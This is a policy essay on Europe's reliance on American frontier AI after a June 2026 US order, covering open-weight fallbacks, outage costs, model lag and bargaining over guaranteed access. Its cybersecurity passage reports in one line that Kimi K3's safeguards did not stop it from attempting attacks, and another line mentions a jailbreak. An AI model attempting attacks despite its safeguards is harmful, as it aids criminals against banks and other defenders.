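In *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) argue that policymakers have confused a cheap way to make money with independence. Both are affiliated with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and published the essay three days after the June order. Their main example is Lovable, founded in Stockholm in 2023, which lets people build a website or an app by describing it in a chat and has raised $540 million at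 a valuation of $6.6 billion. Lovable has no model of its own and sends users' prompts to models from Anthropic and Google, yet Europeans often cite it alongside Mistral as proof that the continent can produce successful AI companies.

In April 2026, images posted on X appeared to show that Anthropic had made an app builder for its own chat product, which would compete with Lovable. A few weeks later Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, although Harvey, Legora and other legal-software companies had built their products on Claude. Kaltheuner and Saari contrast this with earlier software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe, whose suppliers sold them ordinary inputs and had no interest in their markets. They fear that European start-ups will end up doing unpaid research for American labs, taking the risk of finding out which products people want while the labs copy the successful ones or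 buy the companies.

Lovable's suppliers also set its costs and can change their models without notice. Anthropic recently moved from flat-rate to usage-based pricing, which unsettled companies that had built on its models. Kaltheuner and Saari argue that API prices are low because providers are still competing for customers, and that prices will rise once that competition ends. A start-up with €10 million in annual revenue that spends €4 million on models and €4 million on everything else would lose its entire €2 million profit if model prices rose by 50%.

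Much of a start-up's revenue goes to American companies even without a price rise. On 4 June Lovable announced a deal with Google that should increase its use of Google's cloud fivefold. Google's investment fund CapitalG led Lovable's latest funding round, and Google also owns part of Anthropic. Google therefore profits when Lovable grows, whether Lovable uses Google's models or Anthropic's. The European Commission counts more than 4,100 AI start-ups in the EU, together worth €161 billion, but Kaltheuner and Saari object that this count is based on where companies have their headquarters, not on who ends up with the money.

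These financial ties are well documented, but the harm to Lovable is still a prediction. Kaltheuner and Saari give no evidence that it has lost customers to Anthropic. The price of a given quality of AI has so far fallen steeply, rather than rising as they fear. They may be right that providers will eventually raise prices, but at least three American labs would have to stop undercutting one another, and those labs also compete with models that anyone can download.

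Kaltheuner and Saari also address a common reply to their argument, made by von der Leyen, that European companies have data their suppliers lack. They call this data "mythical" and point out that Lovable, which sells the same product to every industry, has to rely on speed, design and popularity instead. Their answer works well for Lovable but less well for the companies in Snabe's blueprint. A turbine maker, for example, is less exposed because it earns its money from turbines, which Anthropic is unlikely to start building.

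Start-ups also hope to protect themselves by staying able to switch between providers. Kaltheuner and Saari reply that switching doesn't help if all providers raise prices, and that a company may have to tune its product to one model to get the best results. Some products, such as one from the German company Langdock, sit between an application and several models to make switching easier, but the application still depends on a handful of model makers, which tend to be American. Being able to move from Anthropic to OpenAI helps a company if Anthropic raises its prices, but offers little protection if the US Commerce Department restricts both.

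The reply they take most seriously is that open-weight models may become good enough for start-ups to run themselves. They object that only a few labs release the largest ones, many licences have restrictions, and running the models still takes chips and cloud services from the same dominant companies. They accept that open-weight models improve a start-up's bargaining position, but do not expect them to make Europe independent. A fallback only has to keep a company running when its usual model becomes unavailable.

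### How an open-weight fallback works

An insurer in Vienna might use an American model through an API to sort claims and draft replies. To prepare a fallback, it would first download an open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would take a little over six hours to download at one gigabit per second. The insurer would also have to read the licence, since some, like Llama 3.2's, exclude companies based in the EU.

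With the weights alone, the insurer can run the model and adapt it but cannot rebuild it. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires.

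The insurer then needs chips. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Mistral's Large 4, would barely fit on one server with eight Nvidia H200s, while Kimi K3 needs three such servers. The insurer can buy the servers or rent them from a European company. Renting from an American cloud provider is often easier, but a US order to that provider could cut off the fallback too.

Adapting a fallback model usually takes longer than installing it, because instructions written for one model often work less well on another. In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, the legal scholar Barczentewicz (2026) warns that the low price of running a weaker model can be misleading, since getting it to perform well takes time and expensive expertise. He uses small Qwen models from Alibaba in a legal research system he is developing, but relies on frontier models to write the code and check the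 small models' work. A company that works this way should finish adapting its fallback while it still has access to the frontier models, because after a cut-off it could no longer use them to check the fallback's work.

To test the fallback, the insurer could run a thousand old claims through both models and have experienced staff compare the results without knowing which model produced which. This would show which tasks the fallback can take over and which should go back to people. The insurer also needs software that can send requests to either model. If it sends 5% of its ordinary work to the fallback every day, it will notice when something breaks, and its staff will learn how the second model behaves.

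A fallback like this protects the insurer if it loses API access, whether because a government orders the cutoff or because the provider raises its prices or goes bankrupt. It doesn't help if the insurer can't replace worn-out chips, or if a product it buys from someone else works only with the American model. The insurer also has no right to the next version of the open-weight model.

### What an 18-day outage costs

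Suppose a company gains €100,000 a day from a foreign model and loses it for 18 days, as long as the June order lasted. With no fallback, it loses €1.8 million. Now suppose it has a fallback that takes two days to switch to and keeps 70% of the value. It loses €100,000 on each of the first two days and €30,000 on each of the other sixteen, or €680,000 in total. In general, the loss is

V × [s + (1 − q)(T − s)],

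where V is the value per day, T the length of the outage in days, s the days needed to switch and q the share of the value that the fallback keeps.

| Preparation | Days to switch | Value kept | Loss over 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No switch | None | €1,800,000 |
| Fallback downloaded but not tested | 10 | 70% | €1,240,000 |
| Tested fallback | 2 | 70% | €680,000 |
| Tested fallback, immediate switch | 0 | 70% | €540,000 |
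| Tested fallback, better model | 2 | 90% | €360,000 |

Testing accounts for half of the tested fallback's benefit, since a company that had only downloaded the weights would save €560,000 instead of €1.12 million. Switching immediately saves €140,000 in any outage of two days or more, while a better model saves €20,000 for every day after the second. The next improvement should therefore be the better model if outages last longer than nine days, and the faster switch if they are shorter.

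In June, most customers could avoid such losses by switching to an older Anthropic model. The first row describes a company that loses all of its supplier's models or whose software works with only one of them. Some of its loss might also be temporary, because staff can process late claims after the outage, but customers who leave for a competitor may not return.

A fallback costs money even when nothing goes wrong. At €2 per chip-hour, three servers with eight chips each cost about €420,000 a year. They save €1.12 million in an 18-day outage, so they pay for themselves only if the chance of such an outage is above 37% a year. If a model that fits on one server works as well, the cost falls to €140,000 a year and the break-even chance to 12.5%. The company could instead wait and rent chips when the outage begins, but it would be competing for them with everyone else who had lost the same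 model.

The servers are a better investment if they do useful work all year. Barczentewicz thinks companies can move a great deal of large-scale, repetitive work to weaker models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, likewise predicts that open-weight models will gain most in repetitive automation. The insurer could sort claims on its own servers every day and use the American model only for difficult cases. It would then pay less for the API, and an outage would disrupt less of its work.

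### How far open-weight models trail

How much value a fallback keeps depends partly on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well and counts the days since then.

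On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. The Next Web reported that Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October. Large 4 is presumably also more than three months behind the frontier, since Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all open-weight models on the index.

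Fable 5 was the first closed model to reach Ergo's score, on the day Anthropic released it in June. By this index, anyone can now download from an American company a model about as good as the one the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw. The advantage that the US government denied to foreigners on 12 June lasted less than six months. However, the index measures general ability, whereas the department was worried about hacking.

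Other estimates of the general lag are similar. Epoch AI put it at three months on average in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026, a gap it compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months using METR's data on the longest tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. When the best closed model can handle a 14-hour task, the best open-weight model can handle one of about eight hours, so a company whose tasks all take less than eight hours would hardly notice the difference.

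These estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and so was only 71 days behind. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which averages four tests, gave Llama 86 points and GPT-4o 95.5, and found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December.

Developers can also train their models to do well on well-known tests, so public results may make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. A company's own work resembles a secret test because no developer has trained on it, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to what the company would experience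 after switching.

The lag is also longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimates it at six to seven months, based on a time when the best open-weight model for such work was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. British and American government tests of Kimi K3 in July had also found a clear gap, although the model was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight one. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Kimi K3's overall score rests on a single benchmark, so it is quite uncertain. They also report that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, which makes it easier to use both for banks testing their own defences and for criminals attacking them.

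The developer of a fallback model can choose to weaken it at tasks a security team needs it for. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still well above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

The length of a model's lag doesn't directly determine how much value a customer loses. A model from September translates an insurance letter about as well as one from December. The Rundown AI reported that on a coding test run by Amazon, Ergo completed 65% of the tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85% at ten times the cost. Ergo therefore completed about three-quarters as many tasks as Claude, close to the 70% in the invented example. But a customer who needed only the tasks Ergo failed would get no value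 from it.

Barczentewicz argues that even a few months can be decisive where someone is working against the user, as in cybersecurity, finance and war. An attacker needs to find only one hole in the large system a defender has to protect. A bank with only the fallback lacks the head start that Project Glasswing gives its members, and it searches for holes with the same tool as any criminal who has downloaded it.

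For other work, the value of a fallback depends on whether companies will still want today's tasks done next year. Interconnects describes open-weight models as always catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A fallback that keeps 90% of the value a company gets from AI today could keep much less in a year if the company has by then built its business around something only the newest models can do.

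### Relying on Chinese models

The best fallback currently comes from China, the other producer state. Lambert's October 2026 timeline of key open-weight models starts with releases from Meta and Mistral in 2023, but all four of its entries for 2026 are Chinese. Amazon and Mistral have since released large models too. A company that wants to avoid Chinese models can now use Ergo, but it would be about three months further behind.

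Beijing can't recall or switch off a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro that runs in Vienna. The insurer also doesn't have to send its data to Moonshot, as it would if it used a chatbot on Moonshot's servers. The model may still have learned to avoid subjects that Chinese regulators consider sensitive. That hardly matters for insurance claims, but a foreign ministry should not use the model to draft a briefing on Taiwan without checking the result. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, so anyone who lets it act on its own should set explicit limits.

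Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of future models. It already keeps a catalogue of technologies that they may not export without permission. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, Beijing added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue, which gave it a say in the sale. It could add model weights too. So far it has allowed companies to publish the weights of their best models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026.

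A developer can also stop releasing new models for commercial reasons. Lambert's timeline includes four releases of Meta's Llama from 2023 and 2024 but none after that. The governments that built on Llama still have their copies, but to keep up they now have to adapt a different company's model.

Washington's policy on Chinese models is unsettled. The framework for testing new models exempts open ones, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes other measures officials have considered. In 2025 the Trump administration discussed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department has weighed putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to their models unless the department granted a licence. Officials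 also discussed an advisory discouraging use of the models. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated and rejected a ban by September. American officials still complain that Chinese labs copy American models through distillation, and Axios says they could still turn to one of these measures.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a more capable hedge than most people assume, but also a more politically exposed one. A European company's exposure depends largely on where it runs the model. If it rents chips from Amazon or Microsoft in Frankfurt, a liability rule for American hosts could lead them to remove Kimi within days. The rule wouldn't apply to a company that owns its servers, but Washington could still pressure that company's government by attaching conditions to chip exports, as it did when it made the United Arab Emirates limit cooperation with China. A company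 with offices in New York would also have to follow American rules there.

Keeping both a Chinese and an American open-weight model would protect the Viennese insurer against most of these measures, since the two governments are unlikely to restrict the same thing at the same time. Storing a second set of weights costs almost nothing, but adapting and testing a second model costs about as much as doing so for the first. Neither copy improves after the download. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. If no better open-weight model appeared for another year, the insurer's best fallback would be 15 months behind.

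## Bargaining for secure access

A fallback model limits the damage from a cut-off, but it becomes outdated, and its owner will eventually want a newer one from abroad. European officials have therefore asked Washington to promise that supply will continue, but so far it has not done so. The terms they can get depend on how much each side would lose if supply stopped.

### When a threat works

Suppose a producer state threatens to cut off a dependent state's access to frontier models unless it repeals a tax on digital services. Carrying out the threat pays only if

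B > R + T,

where B is what the repeal is worth to the producer, R is the revenue its companies lose during the cut-off, and T is the cost of lost trust, meaning later sales that go to other suppliers. The dependent state gives in only if

C < p × L,

where C is what the repeal costs it, L is its loss if the cut-off happens, and p is the probability it gives to that.

In a hypothetical case, the tax is worth €2 billion to each side. The dependent state gains €100 million a day from foreign models and expects a cut-off to last 60 days, so without a fallback it would lose €6 billion. If it sees a 50% chance that the producer will cut off access, its expected loss is €3 billion, and repealing the tax would cost less. The producer's companies would lose €20 million a day, or €1.2 billion over 60 days, plus €500 million in later sales. This total of €1.7 billion is less than the €2 billion that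 repeal is worth to the producer, so the producer has reason to carry out the cut-off.

By the earlier outage formula, a fallback that takes five days to switch to and keeps 70% of the value would cut the dependent state's loss to €2.15 billion. The state's expected loss would then be about €1.1 billion, so it should keep the tax.

The dependent state can also make a cut-off more expensive for the producer. Suppose its data centres serve some of the producer's own citizens, who would lose €10 million a day if relations broke down. A cut-off would then cost the producer €2.3 billion, up by €600 million and more than the repeal is worth. A dependent state that knows this can ignore the threat even without a fallback.

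Real governments may not count their companies' losses in full. Anthropic's lost sales did not stop the Commerce Department in June. But American officials sometimes worry about driving customers away. Reiners (2026) recalls in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the Trump administration loosened controls on Nvidia's chip sales to China in 2025 because it feared losing the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival.

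The June order doesn't fit this model well, because it came with no known demand on foreign governments. Reiners calls it a knee-jerk response to a jailbreak and considers European fears of coercion overblown. If Reiners is right, a few days' notice would have helped Europe much more in June than the power to retaliate.

### What Europe could withhold

ASML is Europe's best-known source of bargaining power. Its most advanced chipmaking machines cost more than $380 million each, and no other company makes them. The Innovator's *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts*, an article on a report by the think tank The Future Society, puts ASML's share of world lithography revenue at about 78%. Europe also has a few smaller sources of bargaining power, such as Austria's EV Group, which has 56% of the market for machines that bond silicon wafers together.

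A ban on new machines would hurt the United States slowly, because Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, would keep using the machines it has. American AI companies might notice little for a year or more. Refusing repairs and spare parts would work faster, but it would harm Taiwanese and South Korean factories that have no part in the dispute and that also make Europe's chips.

The ban would also hurt Europe. Holding back ten machines would delay about $3.8 billion in sales. Washington could retaliate against ASML directly, because the company's San Diego subsidiary makes the light source for its most advanced machines. The Dutch government issues the export licences, so the Netherlands would bear most of the burden of protecting all 27 EU members. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy reduces its bargaining power.

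ASML is more useful to Europe for making offers than for making threats. The US government wants the Netherlands to keep ASML's best machines out of China, and the Dutch government could ask for something in return without stopping any deliveries to Taiwan.

Access to the European market looks like a stronger bargaining tool. If we assume that a fifth of Anthropic's $17 billion in third-quarter revenue came from the EU, losing its customers there for 18 days would cost the company about $670 million. But customers usually buy a service because it is worth more to them than its price, so Europeans who stopped buying American models would probably lose more than the sellers did. The Innovator adds that three American companies hold around 65% of the EU's cloud market, so by shutting them out, Europe would cut itself off from most of its cloud services.

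Attaching conditions to new purchases would be less disruptive, because nobody has to switch off a system already in use. The EU has not used this option well. When it announced plans in 2025 to buy American AI chips, it obtained no promise of continued access to models.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could give the EU another chance to bargain for access. The act would sort public-sector cloud and AI services into four security levels. In *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz objects that the strictest rules would effectively exclude American-owned providers from defence and intelligence work, where Europe most needs the best models. Below the highest level, the act would make an exception for providers from approved countries. A country could not qualify if its rules "impede the provision of state-of-the-art technologies", and Barczentewicz points out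 that, read literally, this rules out any country with export controls.

European lawmakers could offer to rewrite the flawed clause so that American providers qualify once Washington promises not to cut off European customers without notice. They still have time to do this because the act is only a proposal.

The EU also has a law for responding to economic threats, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect in December 2023. It allows tariffs, limits on trade in services, exclusion from public contracts and restrictions on intellectual property rights. Member states must first decide, by a qualified majority, that a foreign country is using trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or one of its members. The June order probably would not have met this condition, because it came with no demand.

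The procedure is slow even in a clear case. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine the facts, and the member states then have about eight weeks to decide, whereas the June order lasted 18 days. The instrument may still deter a long campaign. President Emmanuel Macron of France called for its use in January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland. Trump dropped the threat within days, but share prices had also fallen sharply, so it is unclear how much the instrument contributed.

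Barczentewicz wants the EU to gain leverage it does not yet have by hosting so much computing for American companies that cutting off Europe would also harm their customers in the United States. He thinks this would deter Washington more than lost foreign revenue would. He also wants Europe to move routine work to models it can run itself, so that it would lose less if deterrence failed.

Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and until it hosts far more, American companies could move most of the affected work home. The Innovator reports that grid connections in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin take seven to ten years on average. Barczentewicz himself complains that the act's twelve-month limit on permits leaves environmental review untouched and gives nobody a right to a grid connection. Hosting American computing may also not be enough, as it did not protect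 the United Arab Emirates in June.

### The American offer

The US government's stated policy is to sell allies as much American AI as possible. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government can offer loans and guarantees to support the packages it selects. The order's declared aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

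The order also requires the companies to comply with American export controls. A country that buys a package therefore gets the model on the same terms as any other foreign customer, and the Commerce Department could still send the model's developer another letter. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that buyers of these packages insist on fallback purchase rights and enforceable guarantees of continued service.

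Jacob Helberg makes the fullest American case against national self-sufficiency in AI in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, an essay of July 2026. Helberg is the under secretary of state behind Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperates on the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. He argues that if forty governments each pay for a national cloud and a national model, they will produce forty copies of last year's technology in markets too small to support them, while American companies create the next products and keep the profits. He thinks countries should invent what nobody else can and buy the rest from partners they trust.

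His example is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. The United States had no large maker of 5G radio equipment, so its companies bought from allies and concentrated on cloud services, software and AI.

Helberg is right about the waste, and the record of national programmes supports him. But he does not discuss what happens when a supplier's government stops the supply, and his example of American phone companies suggests why this matters. Those companies could choose among Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, and a base station keeps working even if its maker's government later stops the supply. Washington also kept out Huawei's equipment, which was often cheaper, because it did not trust the Chinese government. Many Europeans now propose the same approach, paying more to avoid a supplier they consider unreliable.

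Woodward and Rogoyski cite a June 2026 presidential memorandum that similarly directs American national-security agencies to use AI models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

Reiners reads Helberg's essay as a dismissal of European ambitions, although Helberg aims it at the United Nations and never names Europe. Other American actions concern Europe more directly. In February the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to oppose foreign rules on data sovereignty and on keeping data within a country's borders (Görgen, *How Trump’s Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty*, 2026). In June nearly three dozen countries signed an American-led declaration that favours growth over strict AI regulation (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026).

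Reiners thinks Washington should simply guarantee access, because it needs European help to break China's hold on critical minerals and because every doubt about American models makes cheap Chinese ones more attractive. If officials never intend to coerce Europe, they would give up little by promising not to. They may hesitate because nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do, but an emergency exception could address that concern. Reiners suspects that Washington instead wants to keep its leverage for when it is convenient. If so, it will not offer a guarantee out of goodwill, and Barczentewicz's plan to make a cut-off harmful to the United States is better, though it would take years.

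### What the talks have produced

In mid-June, days after the order against Anthropic, leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected allies use restricted American models. Macron, the host, has warned that European governments cannot build on models that might disappear overnight. Reiners overstates the case in writing that American controls have only tightened since the summit, because Lutnick withdrew the June order two weeks later. However, Washington has begun approving early users of new models, and no scheme for allies has become public.

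Pax Silica came closer to a written promise. In their founding declaration of December 2025, quoted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, members said they would "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This commits them only to try, and they did not set out what happens if a member stops doing so.

The EU joined Pax Silica in late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, together with Germany, the Netherlands and Greece, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, and his main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models. Reiners reports that he came home without even an informal assurance of access. The EU did get an informal assurance that members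 would not have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's machines, so it kept control of its own leverage. France had blocked EU membership until then.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries in the group after the June summit, plus the EU and Taiwan. He calls it the best-placed forum of its kind but lists the common complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

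On 15 November ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to treat the safety of AI supply chains as a shared task and proposed five working groups. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the signatories did not specify how they would carry out their commitments. It also could not establish how much money had become available from a $250 million fund that the State Department announced in March.

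The declaration concerns outside threats to the group's supplies, above all from China, and contains no known guarantee against a cut-off by another member. According to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), the *Financial Times* expected the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days, but some EU members feared that Washington's broad wording could limit Europe's freedom to regulate. It is unclear whether the Europeans have signed.

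Europe has also looked for partners in the same position. Reiners reported in October that the EU and Canada were preparing a broad partnership, partly to bargain together and explore alternatives to American AI. Bargaining together puts more American revenue at risk and makes it harder for Washington to offer one side better terms to abandon the other. Companies have already begun to combine. In April, Canada's Cohere bought the German developer Aleph Alpha with help from both governments. But Canada and Europe both rely on American chips and frontier models, so working together gives them more bargaining power but not a replacement.

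Austria went further and urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic itself, according to *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026). The report appeared on 30 June, the day Lutnick withdrew the order. Data centres in Vienna would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the order covered every destination and bound Anthropic as an American company. To escape American law, Anthropic would have to move its headquarters, staff and technology, and Washington could require a licence to move the technology. Anthropic's plan to sell shares in the United States makes such a move seem even less likely.

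| Attempt | What Europe hoped to gain | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G7 talks on trusted partners | Access for allies to restricted models | No public scheme |
| Joining Pax Silica | Assured supply of chips and models | EU a member; no assurance |
| San Francisco Declaration | A voice in shared supply-chain policy | Ten signatories; EU signature unconfirmed |
| EU–Canada partnership | Joint bargaining power | Under preparation in October; no known commitment on models |
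| Austria's proposal | Anthropic hosted in the EU | No known agreement |

### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation suggests that assurances alone may not satisfy allies. The United States deliberately degraded civilian GPS signals until President Bill Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and positions could be off by up to 100 metres. Washington said it did not intend to resume. European governments nevertheless agreed in March 2002 to fund Galileo, their own satellite navigation system, over the Pentagon's objections.

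The United States later gave stronger assurances. In 2004 it signed an agreement with the EU to make GPS and Galileo compatible, after Europe changed a planned Galileo signal so that American forces could jam it without jamming their own. In 2007 the Pentagon announced that its next generation of satellites would lack the equipment for blurring the civilian signal. This was about as firm as an assurance can be, since the new satellites would be unable to break the promise. Europe still kept building Galileo, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such assurances are never fully credible.

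The order of events also suggests that Europe got better terms once it had committed to an alternative. The evidence for this is weak, because blurring had become less useful anyway as engineers learned to correct for it.

Frontier AI differs from Galileo in cost and in how quickly it becomes outdated. Galileo cost roughly €10 billion to build, and a ten-year-old satellite still gives a useful position. A frontier capability could cost hundreds of billions, and a model from two years ago is far behind. Europe could end its reliance on GPS by building its own system, but it probably can't do the same with frontier AI. It therefore needs a guarantee of access more than it did in 2002 and has less to bargain with.

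GPS also sends the same civilian signal to everyone within range, so it is hard to cut off one country's banks without cutting off its neighbour's. A model provider can close individual accounts, so a threat can be narrow and easy to carry out. But Europeans already have a free substitute in open-weight models. They had no good substitute for GPS in 2000, when Russia's GLONASS was in poor repair. Woodward and Rogoyski add that private companies own the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to Washington, so a government's promise covers only some of the ways supply can end.

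### What would make a guarantee credible

A promise holds when the party that made it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. In the hypothetical case, the producer stood to gain €300 million from cutting off supply. A penalty above that amount would have removed the incentive to do so.

The penalty for breaking a guarantee of access has to fall on the government that gave it. If a hospital's contract made Anthropic pay for an outage ordered by the US government, Anthropic would charge more and the Commerce Department would act as before. The EU could instead link the guarantee to its chip purchases or to American companies' access to public contracts, and suspend those benefits automatically after a breach. The suspension would also hurt European buyers, but less than shutting down services they already use.

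Advance notice is easier to grant. In the earlier 18-day example, a company with an untested fallback lost €1.24 million because it needed ten days to switch. Ten days' warning would have cut its loss to €540,000. No government will agree to wait ten days if people are using a model to attack hospitals, so a workable rule would allow an immediate suspension for, say, a week. Washington would have to give reasons and consult its allies to extend it.

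Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They also want cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to keep access even when others lose it. The June exemption for American partners shows that a list of exempt organisations is workable, and a standing list could include agencies such as ENISA before an emergency begins.

A reserve copy of a model would reduce Europe's reliance on promises. Software buyers sometimes have a third party hold a program's source code in escrow and release it if the seller goes bankrupt. A developer could likewise deposit encrypted weights in Europe and split the key among itself, a European agency and a neutral country. Any two could unlock the weights, so the agency and the neutral country could do so even if the US government forbade the developer to help.

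But the deposit would be an export, so the Commerce Department would have to approve it in advance and give up the right to withdraw approval. The copy would also give thieves another target. Europe would need chips ready to run the copy and would have to replace it often. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier, so a deposited model much older than that might be no better at general work than one anyone can download, though it would keep its advantage in cybersecurity for longer.

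Running the weights in European data centres every day would solve the problem of old copies. In an extreme case, a European government could then seize the machines and keep the service going. It could probably do so only once, because no American developer would send it another model afterwards. The possibility of seizure might still make Washington more cautious.

The legal form of an agreement matters because one president's promise does not bind the next. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. An agreement with a security exception like the one in the GATS would probably not have stopped the June order either. Woodward and Rogoyski point to security-of-supply arrangements in energy and defence as models, but the Pentagon's arrangements with allies, under which each side helps the other get urgent defence orders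 filled, are not legally binding.

A statute would be firmer, and Congress has passed a similar one for defence goods. In December 2023 it told the State Department to exempt Britain and Australia from most licences for American defence goods, provided that their export controls were comparable to American ones. The exemption began in September 2024. If Congress offered the EU the same bargain for AI, the EU would have to align its export controls with Washington's, including those on ASML's machines. France agreed to let the EU into Pax Silica only after Washington had informally promised not to require such alignment.
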